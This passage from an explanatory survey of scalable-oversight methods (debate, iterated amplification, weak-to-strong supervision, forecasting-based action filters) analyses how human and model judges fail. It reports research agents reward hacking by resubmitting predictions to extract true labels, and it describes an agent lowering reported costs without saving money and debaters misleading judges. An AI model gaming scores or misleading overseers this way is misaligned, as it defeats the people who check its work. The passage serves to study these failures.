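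The result shows that the protocol's rules permit this behavior, but not that trained debaters would learn it. It also measures how much information the debate contains, not whether a person would notice that information or be misled by it. Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the opposing debater looks for small errors that persist over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy they studied. A filter that checks each statement for truth would not block any of these statements.

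### The person at the end of the debate

In every version of debate, a person, or a model that has learned to predict what a person would say, assesses the final claim. The proofs assume that these assessments are right. Zhang and colleagues observe that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) list judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem.

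How much this matters depends on how easily the judge can check the final claim. The version of a library is recorded. If two models debate whether the storage agent may delete a folder, the dispute might end with whether the second site has a copy of the customer database, which a manager can look up. Other debates end with a question that takes expertise to answer, such as whether a study's methods are flawed.

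Small claims can still be hard to judge. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Irving and colleagues raise a similar concern about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. A debate could narrow the proof to one inference that is simple in form but full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge might be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, or might miss a hidden flaw.

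Irving and colleagues also discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of whether its logic is valid. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, and training then rewards Alice for agreeing with the judge's false belief. A model that learns to predict the judge's verdicts will learn this bias too.

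Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including better training for judges and a majority vote among them. Voting reduces independent errors but makes a shared bias worse. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

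Some questions have no agreed answer. If the debate is about how many months of old backups a company may delete to save money, people may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In the caffeine example, Alice wins if she correctly predicts how the raters will split. On a question of values, the same rule would reward a good forecast of opinion, but developers would still have to decide whose opinion counts and what the agent should do when raters are divided.

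Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by arguing that a question can't be answered with confidence. The judge would have to be strict about this, or debaters could win every time by claiming that nothing is certain. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance too often, but they would find it harder to notice when a debater who should have admitted ignorance gave a confident answer that the opponent couldn't refute.

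## Iterated amplification: building a stronger judge from many small answers

Iterated amplification is a training scheme in which a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the model in training, and the model then learns to give the same answer without the help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks that no single person can do or judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. The person works through a tree of subquestions, while debate takes less work because it follows a single branch of the tree.

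### The loop

1. A person splits a hard question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer at once, without the split.
5. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the loop starts again.

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for the person and the copies working together. Each round trains the next model to imitate that team:

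> Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify^H(Xₙ)

In the training formula, the verdict J then measures how well the model's response matches the team's answer. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, learned in a similar way. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have picked alone, then trained the network to pick those moves. The rules of a game determine who won, but nothing outside the loop in iterated amplification determines whether an answer is good, so the standard comes entirely from how the person splits questions and combines answers.

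Suppose the question is whether the company with the storage agent still needs a set of old backups. A manager might ask whether any law or contract requires the company to keep them, whether they hold data that exists nowhere else, and what they cost to store. The subquestion about unique data divides into two more: whether the second site has a copy of each file, and whether those copies still open.

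At first the model answers at random, so the manager can answer only questions that are easy to look up, such as whether a particular file exists at the second site. The model learns to answer these questions. The manager can then ask copies of the model about each file in a folder and combine their answers into one for the folder. Once the model has learned to answer questions about folders, the manager can use copies of it to answer questions about the whole set of backups. If each question splits into five at each of six levels, the final answer depends on 5⁶, or 15,625, of the smallest questions, but the manager never has to read more than five answers at a time.

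The finished model answers without the tree, which makes it fast enough to guide an agent at work. But it may reach its answers in a completely different way, and a manager who reads "the company can delete these backups" has no record of subanswers to check.

### Twenty answers that all have to be right

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 subanswers, each of which is right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

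> 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So about a third of the time, the manager can't rely on the conclusion, even though the model gets only one subquestion in 50 wrong. If each of the 20 subanswers depended on 20 smaller ones with the same accuracy, all 400 would be right only 0.03% of the time. Step 4 makes this worse, because the model learns to repeat any error that reaches the combined answer.

Many conclusions are less sensitive to a single error. If one copy of the model gets the storage cost slightly wrong, the decision probably stays the same. But "every file has a copy elsewhere" is false if even one file doesn't have one.

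Cross-checking the subanswers helps a lot if their errors are independent. When three copies answer each subquestion and the majority answer is used, each subanswer is right 99.9% of the time, and all 20 are right about 98% of the time. This requires three times as many answers.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more flexible vote. They kept asking a model the same subquestion until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, then

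> P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.98 and a lead of three votes, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 118,000 subquestions, and all 20 subanswers are right 99.98% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves, and their system made every move correctly. Each call to the model produced a single move, and the system discarded badly formatted answers because they often come with faulty reasoning. Leading models that tried to solve the whole puzzle at once had failed beyond five or six disks.

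The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers defined the steps in advance and every step has one right answer. Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots. If all the copies give the same wrong answer to 1% of subquestions, no number of votes can raise the chance of 20 right answers above 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In variant A of the server example, if a model takes matching names and sizes as proof of a duplicate, every copy of the model will make that mistake. Someone has to compare the contents of the files to catch it.

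### Experiments from 2018 and 2021

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model received a rule that sends each of up to 64 symbols to another symbol, and had to work out where a given symbol ends up after the rule is applied many times. This question splits into two smaller ones, because applying the rule 32 times is the same as applying it 16 times and then another 16.

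The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of the splits, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each further level of splitting, as the calculation above suggests.

However, no person took part in the experiments. A hand-written algorithm split the questions and combined the answers, and the smallest questions always received correct answers. The experiments therefore show that the loop can remain accurate when every split is right. Christiano and colleagues say the tests don't show whether people can split interesting questions about the real world.

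People did take part three years later in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so a fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one was left. At each level, people wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two of the model's. A person could judge a summary of the whole book by reading the summaries one level down. Without the split, each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much, because the person would have had to read the book.

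Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, and had two people read each one. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and read more like lists of events. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they contained the errors from every level below.

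The raters could not catch many of those errors because they compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. A faithful summary of a mistaken summary could therefore earn a good rating. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model received only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

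Wu and colleagues left out two parts of the 2018 scheme: choosing how to split the task, and training a final model to summarize a book in one step. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on a small part of it.

### Model-assisted review in 2026

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification. They attribute this to the cost of having people split every task. Recent work still uses a tree of subtasks but usually has a model do the splitting, and often uses the result to help people review a model's work instead of to train a new model.

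Shi, Christ and colleagues report the largest recent test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception by a model and deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others had help from a Gemini model, which split the question, drafted answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Gemini then either split the open parts further or combined everything into a final answer, which the rater reviewed. The committee's answer to each question was the most common answer among three raters.

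| Questions | Committee right, alone | Committee right, with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini alone was right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Detailed plans for unsafe actions | 89.7% | 84.9% |

The rounded counts here are derived from the published figures. Gemini was wrong on about 1,450 questions. The committees corrected roughly 520 of these on their own but only about 320 with Gemini's help. With help, they also gave about 290 more right answers on questions that Gemini had already answered correctly, so the overall score rose. But their judgments became less useful as a training signal for Gemini, because a developer needs human labels most where the model is wrong, and the subtasks made people less accurate on those questions. The miss rate on unsafe plans also rose by almost half, from 10.3% to 15.1%.

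A likely reason is that the raters had little left to answer. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subanswers, so the raters mostly read and accepted its drafts, much like the Claude Code users who clicked through permission prompts.

Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the gap. On two of the eight datasets, the Gemini model used for comparison could search the web, while the one helping the raters could not. They also did not train a model on the judgments. Because Gemini chose the splits, the result is stronger evidence against this form of assisted review than against the 2018 proposal, in which a person decides what to ask.

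How a model presents its help seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. For the old backups, that would mean giving the manager the two file listings without the model's opinion that they match. Another remedy, from Shi and colleagues, is to record the person's own judgment before showing any advice.

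### Can people split a hard judgment?

Iterated amplification assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues defend this assumption by comparison with human organizations, which often outperform any individual member. They argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no office politics or conflicting interests. The copies also don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, their answer is still a better training signal than the model could produce alone, and the next round can build on it.

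One example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see which design works better would take a decade. A person can instead ask separate questions about cost, capacity, delays and the effects on particular neighborhoods, and divide each question further.

This argument shows how the average answer could improve from round to round, but not that every kind of error shrinks. If the splits never include a certain consideration, the model can improve for many rounds and still leave it out of its answers.

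Wu and colleagues describe a kind of question where this is likely. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through small details in many chapters, each too minor for a chapter summary. The theme is then missing from the final summary, even if every chapter summary is good. Variant C of the server example poses the same problem. A reviewer who asks about each of the agent's three steps separately gets three reassuring answers, so someone also has to ask which copies remain after all three steps.

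An earlier, smaller test suggests that whether splitting questions into subtasks helps depends on the type of question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split questions it was unsure about and passed the least certain parts to people. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each set had only about 15 to 30 questions, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human judgment, because people received only 0.5% of the subtasks there.

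There was no gain on any of the three sets about deception because the model chose unhelpful subtasks. When it was given a conversation about gardening and asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously, it produced subtasks about gardening. None of them concerned deception, so answering them all well couldn't help.

Subtasks that are each done well can also combine into a bad result. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes a version of amplification in which a very capable model splits tasks and a human-level model solves and judges the parts. In its example, an agent books dinner for a group by asking what each guest likes, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and reserving a table. If the agent combines the same steps in the wrong order, it reserves a table at every restaurant that anyone likes. The proposal depends on a model trained on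 well-judged parts also learning to combine them well, which Mai and colleagues say researchers still have to test.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that are hard to divide, and divides the supervision by expertise instead. Each specialist only has to rule out answers within their own field. For example, a database engineer may not know what caused an outage but still be sure that it wasn't the database.

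### What the person still decides

Iterated amplification relies on human judgment to split a question into smaller ones, answer the smallest and combine the results. As with the final claims in a debate, a person can look up some of the smallest answers but needs expertise to assess others.

How a person splits a question is harder to check, because a missing sub-question leaves no wrong answer to notice. People can't take part in every training question, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and use it to produce the training answers. If the manager never asks about legal requirements, the second model will omit that question too, and the omission will affect every answer about backups that the main model learns from.

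Dung and Mai expect amplification to reach a limit because splitting a task may become too complex for people. Christiano and colleagues would let the model suggest subquestions once it is capable enough. The person would then have to judge whether the list is complete, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

Combining the answers requires decisions about values as well as facts, such as how much risk to accept in return for lower storage costs. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these value judgments from the way people combine answers. The model would then learn the priorities of whoever combined them, and a manager responsible for the storage budget might accept a risk that the customers would refuse.

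## Weak-to-strong supervision: training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker supervisor labels a set of examples, and developers train a more capable model, the student, on those labels without first correcting the mistakes in them. They hope the student will learn the task the supervisor intended and become more accurate than the labels. Debate and iterated amplification, by contrast, are meant to improve the judge's verdicts before a model learns from them.

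Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were hopeful because a large model learns so much from pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then doesn't have to teach it anything new. If a manager marks a few hundred old folders as safe or unsafe to delete and gets some wrong, the labels may still show a capable model which question the manager is asking.

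### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The case that matters most is a person supervising a model that is better at the task, but this is hard to study because nobody can reliably mark the model's answers. Burns and colleagues therefore put a small model in the person's place:

1. They fine-tuned a small model (trained it further on one task) with true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, with whatever errors it made.
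3. They fine-tuned a large model on the supervisor's labels. This model is the student.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the largest gain it could be expected to make:

> PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

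If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 20/30, or two thirds. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from true labels.

Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how many errors remain. The student in this example still gets one answer in five wrong, twice as many as the ceiling model. PGR is also unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

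### Results from 2023

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. The table gives results for plain training on the supervisor's labels.

| Task | What the model had to do | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
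| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and up to about 0.4 or more when the capability gap was small |
| Reward modeling | Predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, even though they were trained only to match the supervisors' labels. The results were weakest on reward modeling, the task closest to real training, since companies use reward models to produce the training signal for their assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers find better methods.

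In chess, a larger student recovered less of the gap from the same supervisor, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Results improved when the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then labeled puzzles for the next one, and so on up to the largest. The same chain gave only small improvements on the language tasks in early tests and none in reward modeling. It also requires each model to be good enough to supervise the next, and Dung and Mai point out that a sudden jump in capability between generations would break the chain.

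### Letting the student overrule the labels

The largest improvement came from a change to the training target, which Burns and colleagues call an auxiliary confidence loss. The student no longer learns to match the label alone. Its target is a mixture:

> target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% probability and the student leans toward "yes". The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training strengthens the student's own answer even though the supervisor's label favors "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

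The method reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it helps only if the student learned the right answer in pretraining. It also requires a rough estimate of the share of answers that should be "yes". Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding cutoff to make half of the answers "yes". For unbalanced data, they say developers should estimate the share from the supervisor's labels. Some related losses they tried failed when one answer was much rarer than the other. That is a problem for judging an agent's actions, because very few actions are harmful, and a supervisor that overlooks half of the harmful ones will also underestimate how many there are.

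### Random and systematic errors

Whether a student can do better than its labels depends on the kind of errors in them. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are random. If the student recognizes that 101 examples are all of the same type, the majority of their labels will be right more than 99.9% of the time, so the student can learn the right answer for the whole group. But if the supervisor gets every example of one type wrong, more examples only make the wrong answer look more certain.

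Burns and colleagues checked this with artificial supervisors. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then used a simple classifier as the supervisor. It used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student gained very little from this supervisor, although it was as accurate as the labels with random errors.

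A student can also learn from examples that are easy for the supervisor and apply the lesson to harder ones. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 explanation by Shin and colleagues, in which the student learns from examples that contain a simple pattern the supervisor can detect. In the storage example, some folders might contain both records that exist nowhere else and a file called "only copy", which even a weak supervisor would notice. The supervisor labels those folders correctly, and the student can learn from them that unique records matter, even in folders without such a file. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes the effect mathematically as bringing out features the student has already learned.

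Variant B of the server example, in which the agent lowers the reported cost without saving any money, is a case of systematic error. Suppose the supervisor reviews 1,000 changes and counts each one as a success if the reported cost fell. In 900 cases the report is accurate, so the verdict is right. In the other 100, the agent only removed billing labels, and the supervisor wrongly counts the changes as successes.

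| Rule the student could learn | Supervisor's verdicts it matches | Correct answers it gives |
|---|---|---|
| The reported cost fell | 1,000 | 900 |
| The company's actual cost fell | 900 | 1,000 |

Plain training favors the rule that matches more verdicts. The student then has the same accuracy as its supervisor, so the PGR is 0. If the 100 errors had been random, no simple rule would have matched all the verdicts, and the actual cost would have been the best thing to learn.

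The confidence loss could help a student that already correctly predicts that removing a billing label saves nothing. With α at 0.75, its target for those cases would be 0.25, which is closer to its own answer than to the supervisor's. But if the student initially relies on the report, the same loss increases that reliance.

A student with this blind spot would do more damage as a judge. It judges 90% of the 1,000 changes correctly, but an agent in training doesn't choose among those changes at random. Removing labels is easy and earns full reward, so training would make the agent do it more often. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models, and they list as future work whether such a model stays reliable when another system trains against it.

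### Where people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues name two main ways in which their experiments may make the method look better than it would be with human supervisors.

The first is that people may be easier for a model to imitate than other models are. In the experiments, the student models were fairly bad at copying the supervisor's errors, and the largest students copied the fewest. But pretraining data is full of human opinions and mistakes, so a very capable model may be good at predicting what a person would say. It could then match human labels by predicting the person's answer instead of answering the question itself.

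In an extreme test, every question included the supervisor's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match the labels by repeating the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with enough uncertainty that the true value could have been zero. A person's verdict would not normally appear in the question, but a model that predicts people well could often guess it.

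The second difference is that the student's pretraining data may have included much of the tested knowledge. People discuss simple science questions online, for example, so GPT-4's pretraining data probably contained many of the answers. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any human-written text, which could make it harder to elicit.

In an experiment with images, an older classifier, AlexNet, supervised two models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. It is somewhat reassuring that a student can improve on its supervisor even if it has never seen the answers before, although people can easily recognize the objects in these pictures.

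### Errors that models share

A student is unlikely to correct an error that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

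If two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence and whether two wrong answers are the same.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This is a correlation, so something else about those tasks may explain part of it. Goel and colleagues think students gain more because the two models know different things. A supervisor may also know some answers that the student doesn't. If so, the usual ceiling is too low, and a PGR above 1 is possible in principle.

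Unfortunately, they also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many.

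Kim and colleagues also had some of these models judge the others. A judge marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever it couldn't answer the question correctly. In weak-to-strong supervision, the student is more capable than its supervisor, so the supervisor's labels will contain this second kind of error.

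Using several supervisors helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper cites earlier research in which the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

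If n forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average out to zero over many questions, and each pair of them has an error correlation of r, then averaging their forecasts multiplies the squared error by

> (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Averaging three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance by only 15% compared with a single model. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%. The same arithmetic applies to an action filter that averages several models' estimates of harm.

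### Using fewer labels

If labels only point to knowledge that the student already has, developers might be able to do without most of them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports tests of several ways to do this. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The starting methods included carefully prompting the student without training it, and training it on the answers it had given beforehand. Most of the starting methods had a PGR of only about 0.2.

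A more successful method used consistency as a signal. If a model says that answer A is better than answer B with probability 0.8, it should give the same probability when B comes first. A model that favors whichever answer comes first fails this test, and checking for this doesn't require knowing which answer is better. The method searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that consistently separates better answers from worse ones, then trains the student to be confident and to give the same judgment in either order. It reached a PGR of 0.93.

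Even this method depends on the supervisor's labels. It uses them in the first stage of training and again to decide which of two groups of answers is better, because the internal pattern only separates the groups. The method chooses the ranking that agrees with most of the labels, so a supervisor who is wrong more than half the time would lead the student to prefer the worse answers.

Consistency also can't reveal a systematic error. A student that judges savings by the cost report gives the same answer regardless of the order in which it sees two options, and can be completely confident each time.

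### Nine agents work on the method

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 came up with the consistency method. Wen and colleagues gave them the problem, and the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results in a forum. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They made faster progress when each started with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas.

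The comparison favors the agents somewhat. They worked for 800 hours in total and started with the code for the researchers' methods. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever version happened to do best on the test questions.

The agents also found ways to cheat. One trick was to change a single prediction, submit the whole set again and see whether the score went up, which revealed the true label for that question. On a programming task, agents ran the code to find out whether it was correct, without using the supervisor or the student. Both are reward hacking, and Wen and colleagues say they had predicted none of the agents' hacks.

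Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one also worked on programming. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, using one that had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment rather than the best one. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew because they asked it only for one-word choices between two answers.

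### When there are no true labels

All of this research depends on true labels. The agents improved their methods using a score based on those labels. Burns and colleagues also checked their students against true labels many times while developing their methods, though they reserved GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets for the final test. PGR requires true labels both to measure the student's accuracy and to train the ceiling model.

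When the capability gap was large, students in the reward-modeling experiments became more accurate at first, then less accurate as they started to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 0.05, and by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but identifying that point requires the true labels.

Without true labels, developers can still count how often the student and the supervisor disagree. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 20 questions out of 100, the student could be 20 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor, 20 points less accurate, or anything in between.

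Sometimes later events reveal the correct answer. In variant B, the next invoice would show that the company had saved nothing. Developers can also test a student on questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over to the rest. But a student could answer those questions correctly and still repeat the supervisor's view wherever people can't check it. Burns and colleagues assume that a model has no long-term goals after pretraining and isn't pretending to cooperate. If that is wrong, good results on the known questions would be weak evidence about the others. Even feedback that is always correct does not guarantee honest answers, as the next section explains.

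For some tasks, the "true" label is a human judgment. In reward modeling, it records which answer a person preferred. A PGR of 1 would mean the student predicts people's preferences as well as a model trained on them directly, including cases where people preferred the worse answer.

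## Whether a predictor escapes the limits of human judgment

In debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision, a model learns from someone's judgments and can learn that person's mistakes too. A predictor can learn from outcomes instead. If it gives a 2% chance that a command will take the customer database offline within an hour, the company will know an hour later whether that happened, even if nobody there could have judged the command beforehand.

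A predictor can escape the limits of human judgment on questions whose outcomes are soon known. But an action filter also has to answer questions whose outcomes arrive years later or never, and people decide what counts as harm.

### Outcomes in place of a judge

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

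> p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes as giving forecasters an incentive to state their true belief. By contrast, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a simple reward for being right does not penalize overconfidence, so a model that believes an event is 60% likely loses nothing by claiming 100%.

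A model can be trained with a proper scoring rule without anyone understanding how it arrives at its probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested models trained with several of these rules on 965 questions held back from training. Every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model, and its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. It is hard to say which rule works best because the versions generated different amounts of text during training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) found a similar benefit on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 500 synthetic ones. Training on outcomes improved forecasts more than asking the model repeatedly and taking the median answer, and the trained model beat much larger models.

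*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports modest gains of 5–10% of the Brier score in two early studies, and that long training can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. That would be a serious fault in a filter, which has to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

### AI forecasters against people

In 2024, people still forecast better than language models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published scores from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 alone and 0.122 when given the crowd's forecast. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), but on different questions, so the scores are only roughly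 comparable. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters above AI systems and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the benchmark it runs, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Parity here means that the difference was not statistically significant. On September 5, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

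*Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI equals the best people. The tournaments do show that these systems can do more than repeat the typical person's opinion, since repeating it would not win a tournament against hundreds of other forecasters.

### Forecasting the effect of an action

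Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen. A filter has to estimate what will happen if the agent takes a particular action, compared with what will happen if it doesn't. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this kind and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

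An accurate conditional forecast can still lead a filter to the wrong decision. Suppose a company's records contain 1,000 deletions of backup folders, only one of which lost any data. If engineers compared the files before each deletion, the records show that it is safe to delete a folder after someone has checked it, but not that an agent can safely delete a folder it hasn't checked. The filter needs an estimate of what the agent's deletion would cause, which the past frequency alone doesn't provide.

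Harm is also rare, so the choice of scoring rule matters. Suppose an action's true risk is 1%, the predictor estimates 0.1%, and the filter blocks actions above 0.2%. The filter wrongly allows the action, but the predictor's expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than a perfect predictor's, because the penalty for an error of 0.9 percentage points is the same at any level of risk. Under a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to an event that then happens, the expected score is about 25% worse.

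The filter also limits the data it can learn from, because when it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether that action would have caused harm. The company can therefore discover harmful actions that the filter allowed but not harmless ones that it blocked, and a predictor that overestimates one kind of risk may never receive the data that would correct it. Running blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system would provide some of the missing outcomes.

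### What people still decide

A forecast can be scored against the outcome only if the question is precise. "The agent harms the company" is too vague to score. "Nobody can restore the customer database within 24 hours" is precise, but it leaves out leaked data, lost older backups and false cost reports, so someone has to choose which of these count as harm.

In LawZero's safety case for the Scientist AI, its proposed predictor without goals, Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designer. They say that a definition robust enough to withstand optimization by a capable system would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their proposal can use a less robust definition because the definition affects only the filter, and the predictor can account for several readings of an ambiguous definition. But the filter will not check for a kind of harm that fits none of those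 readings.

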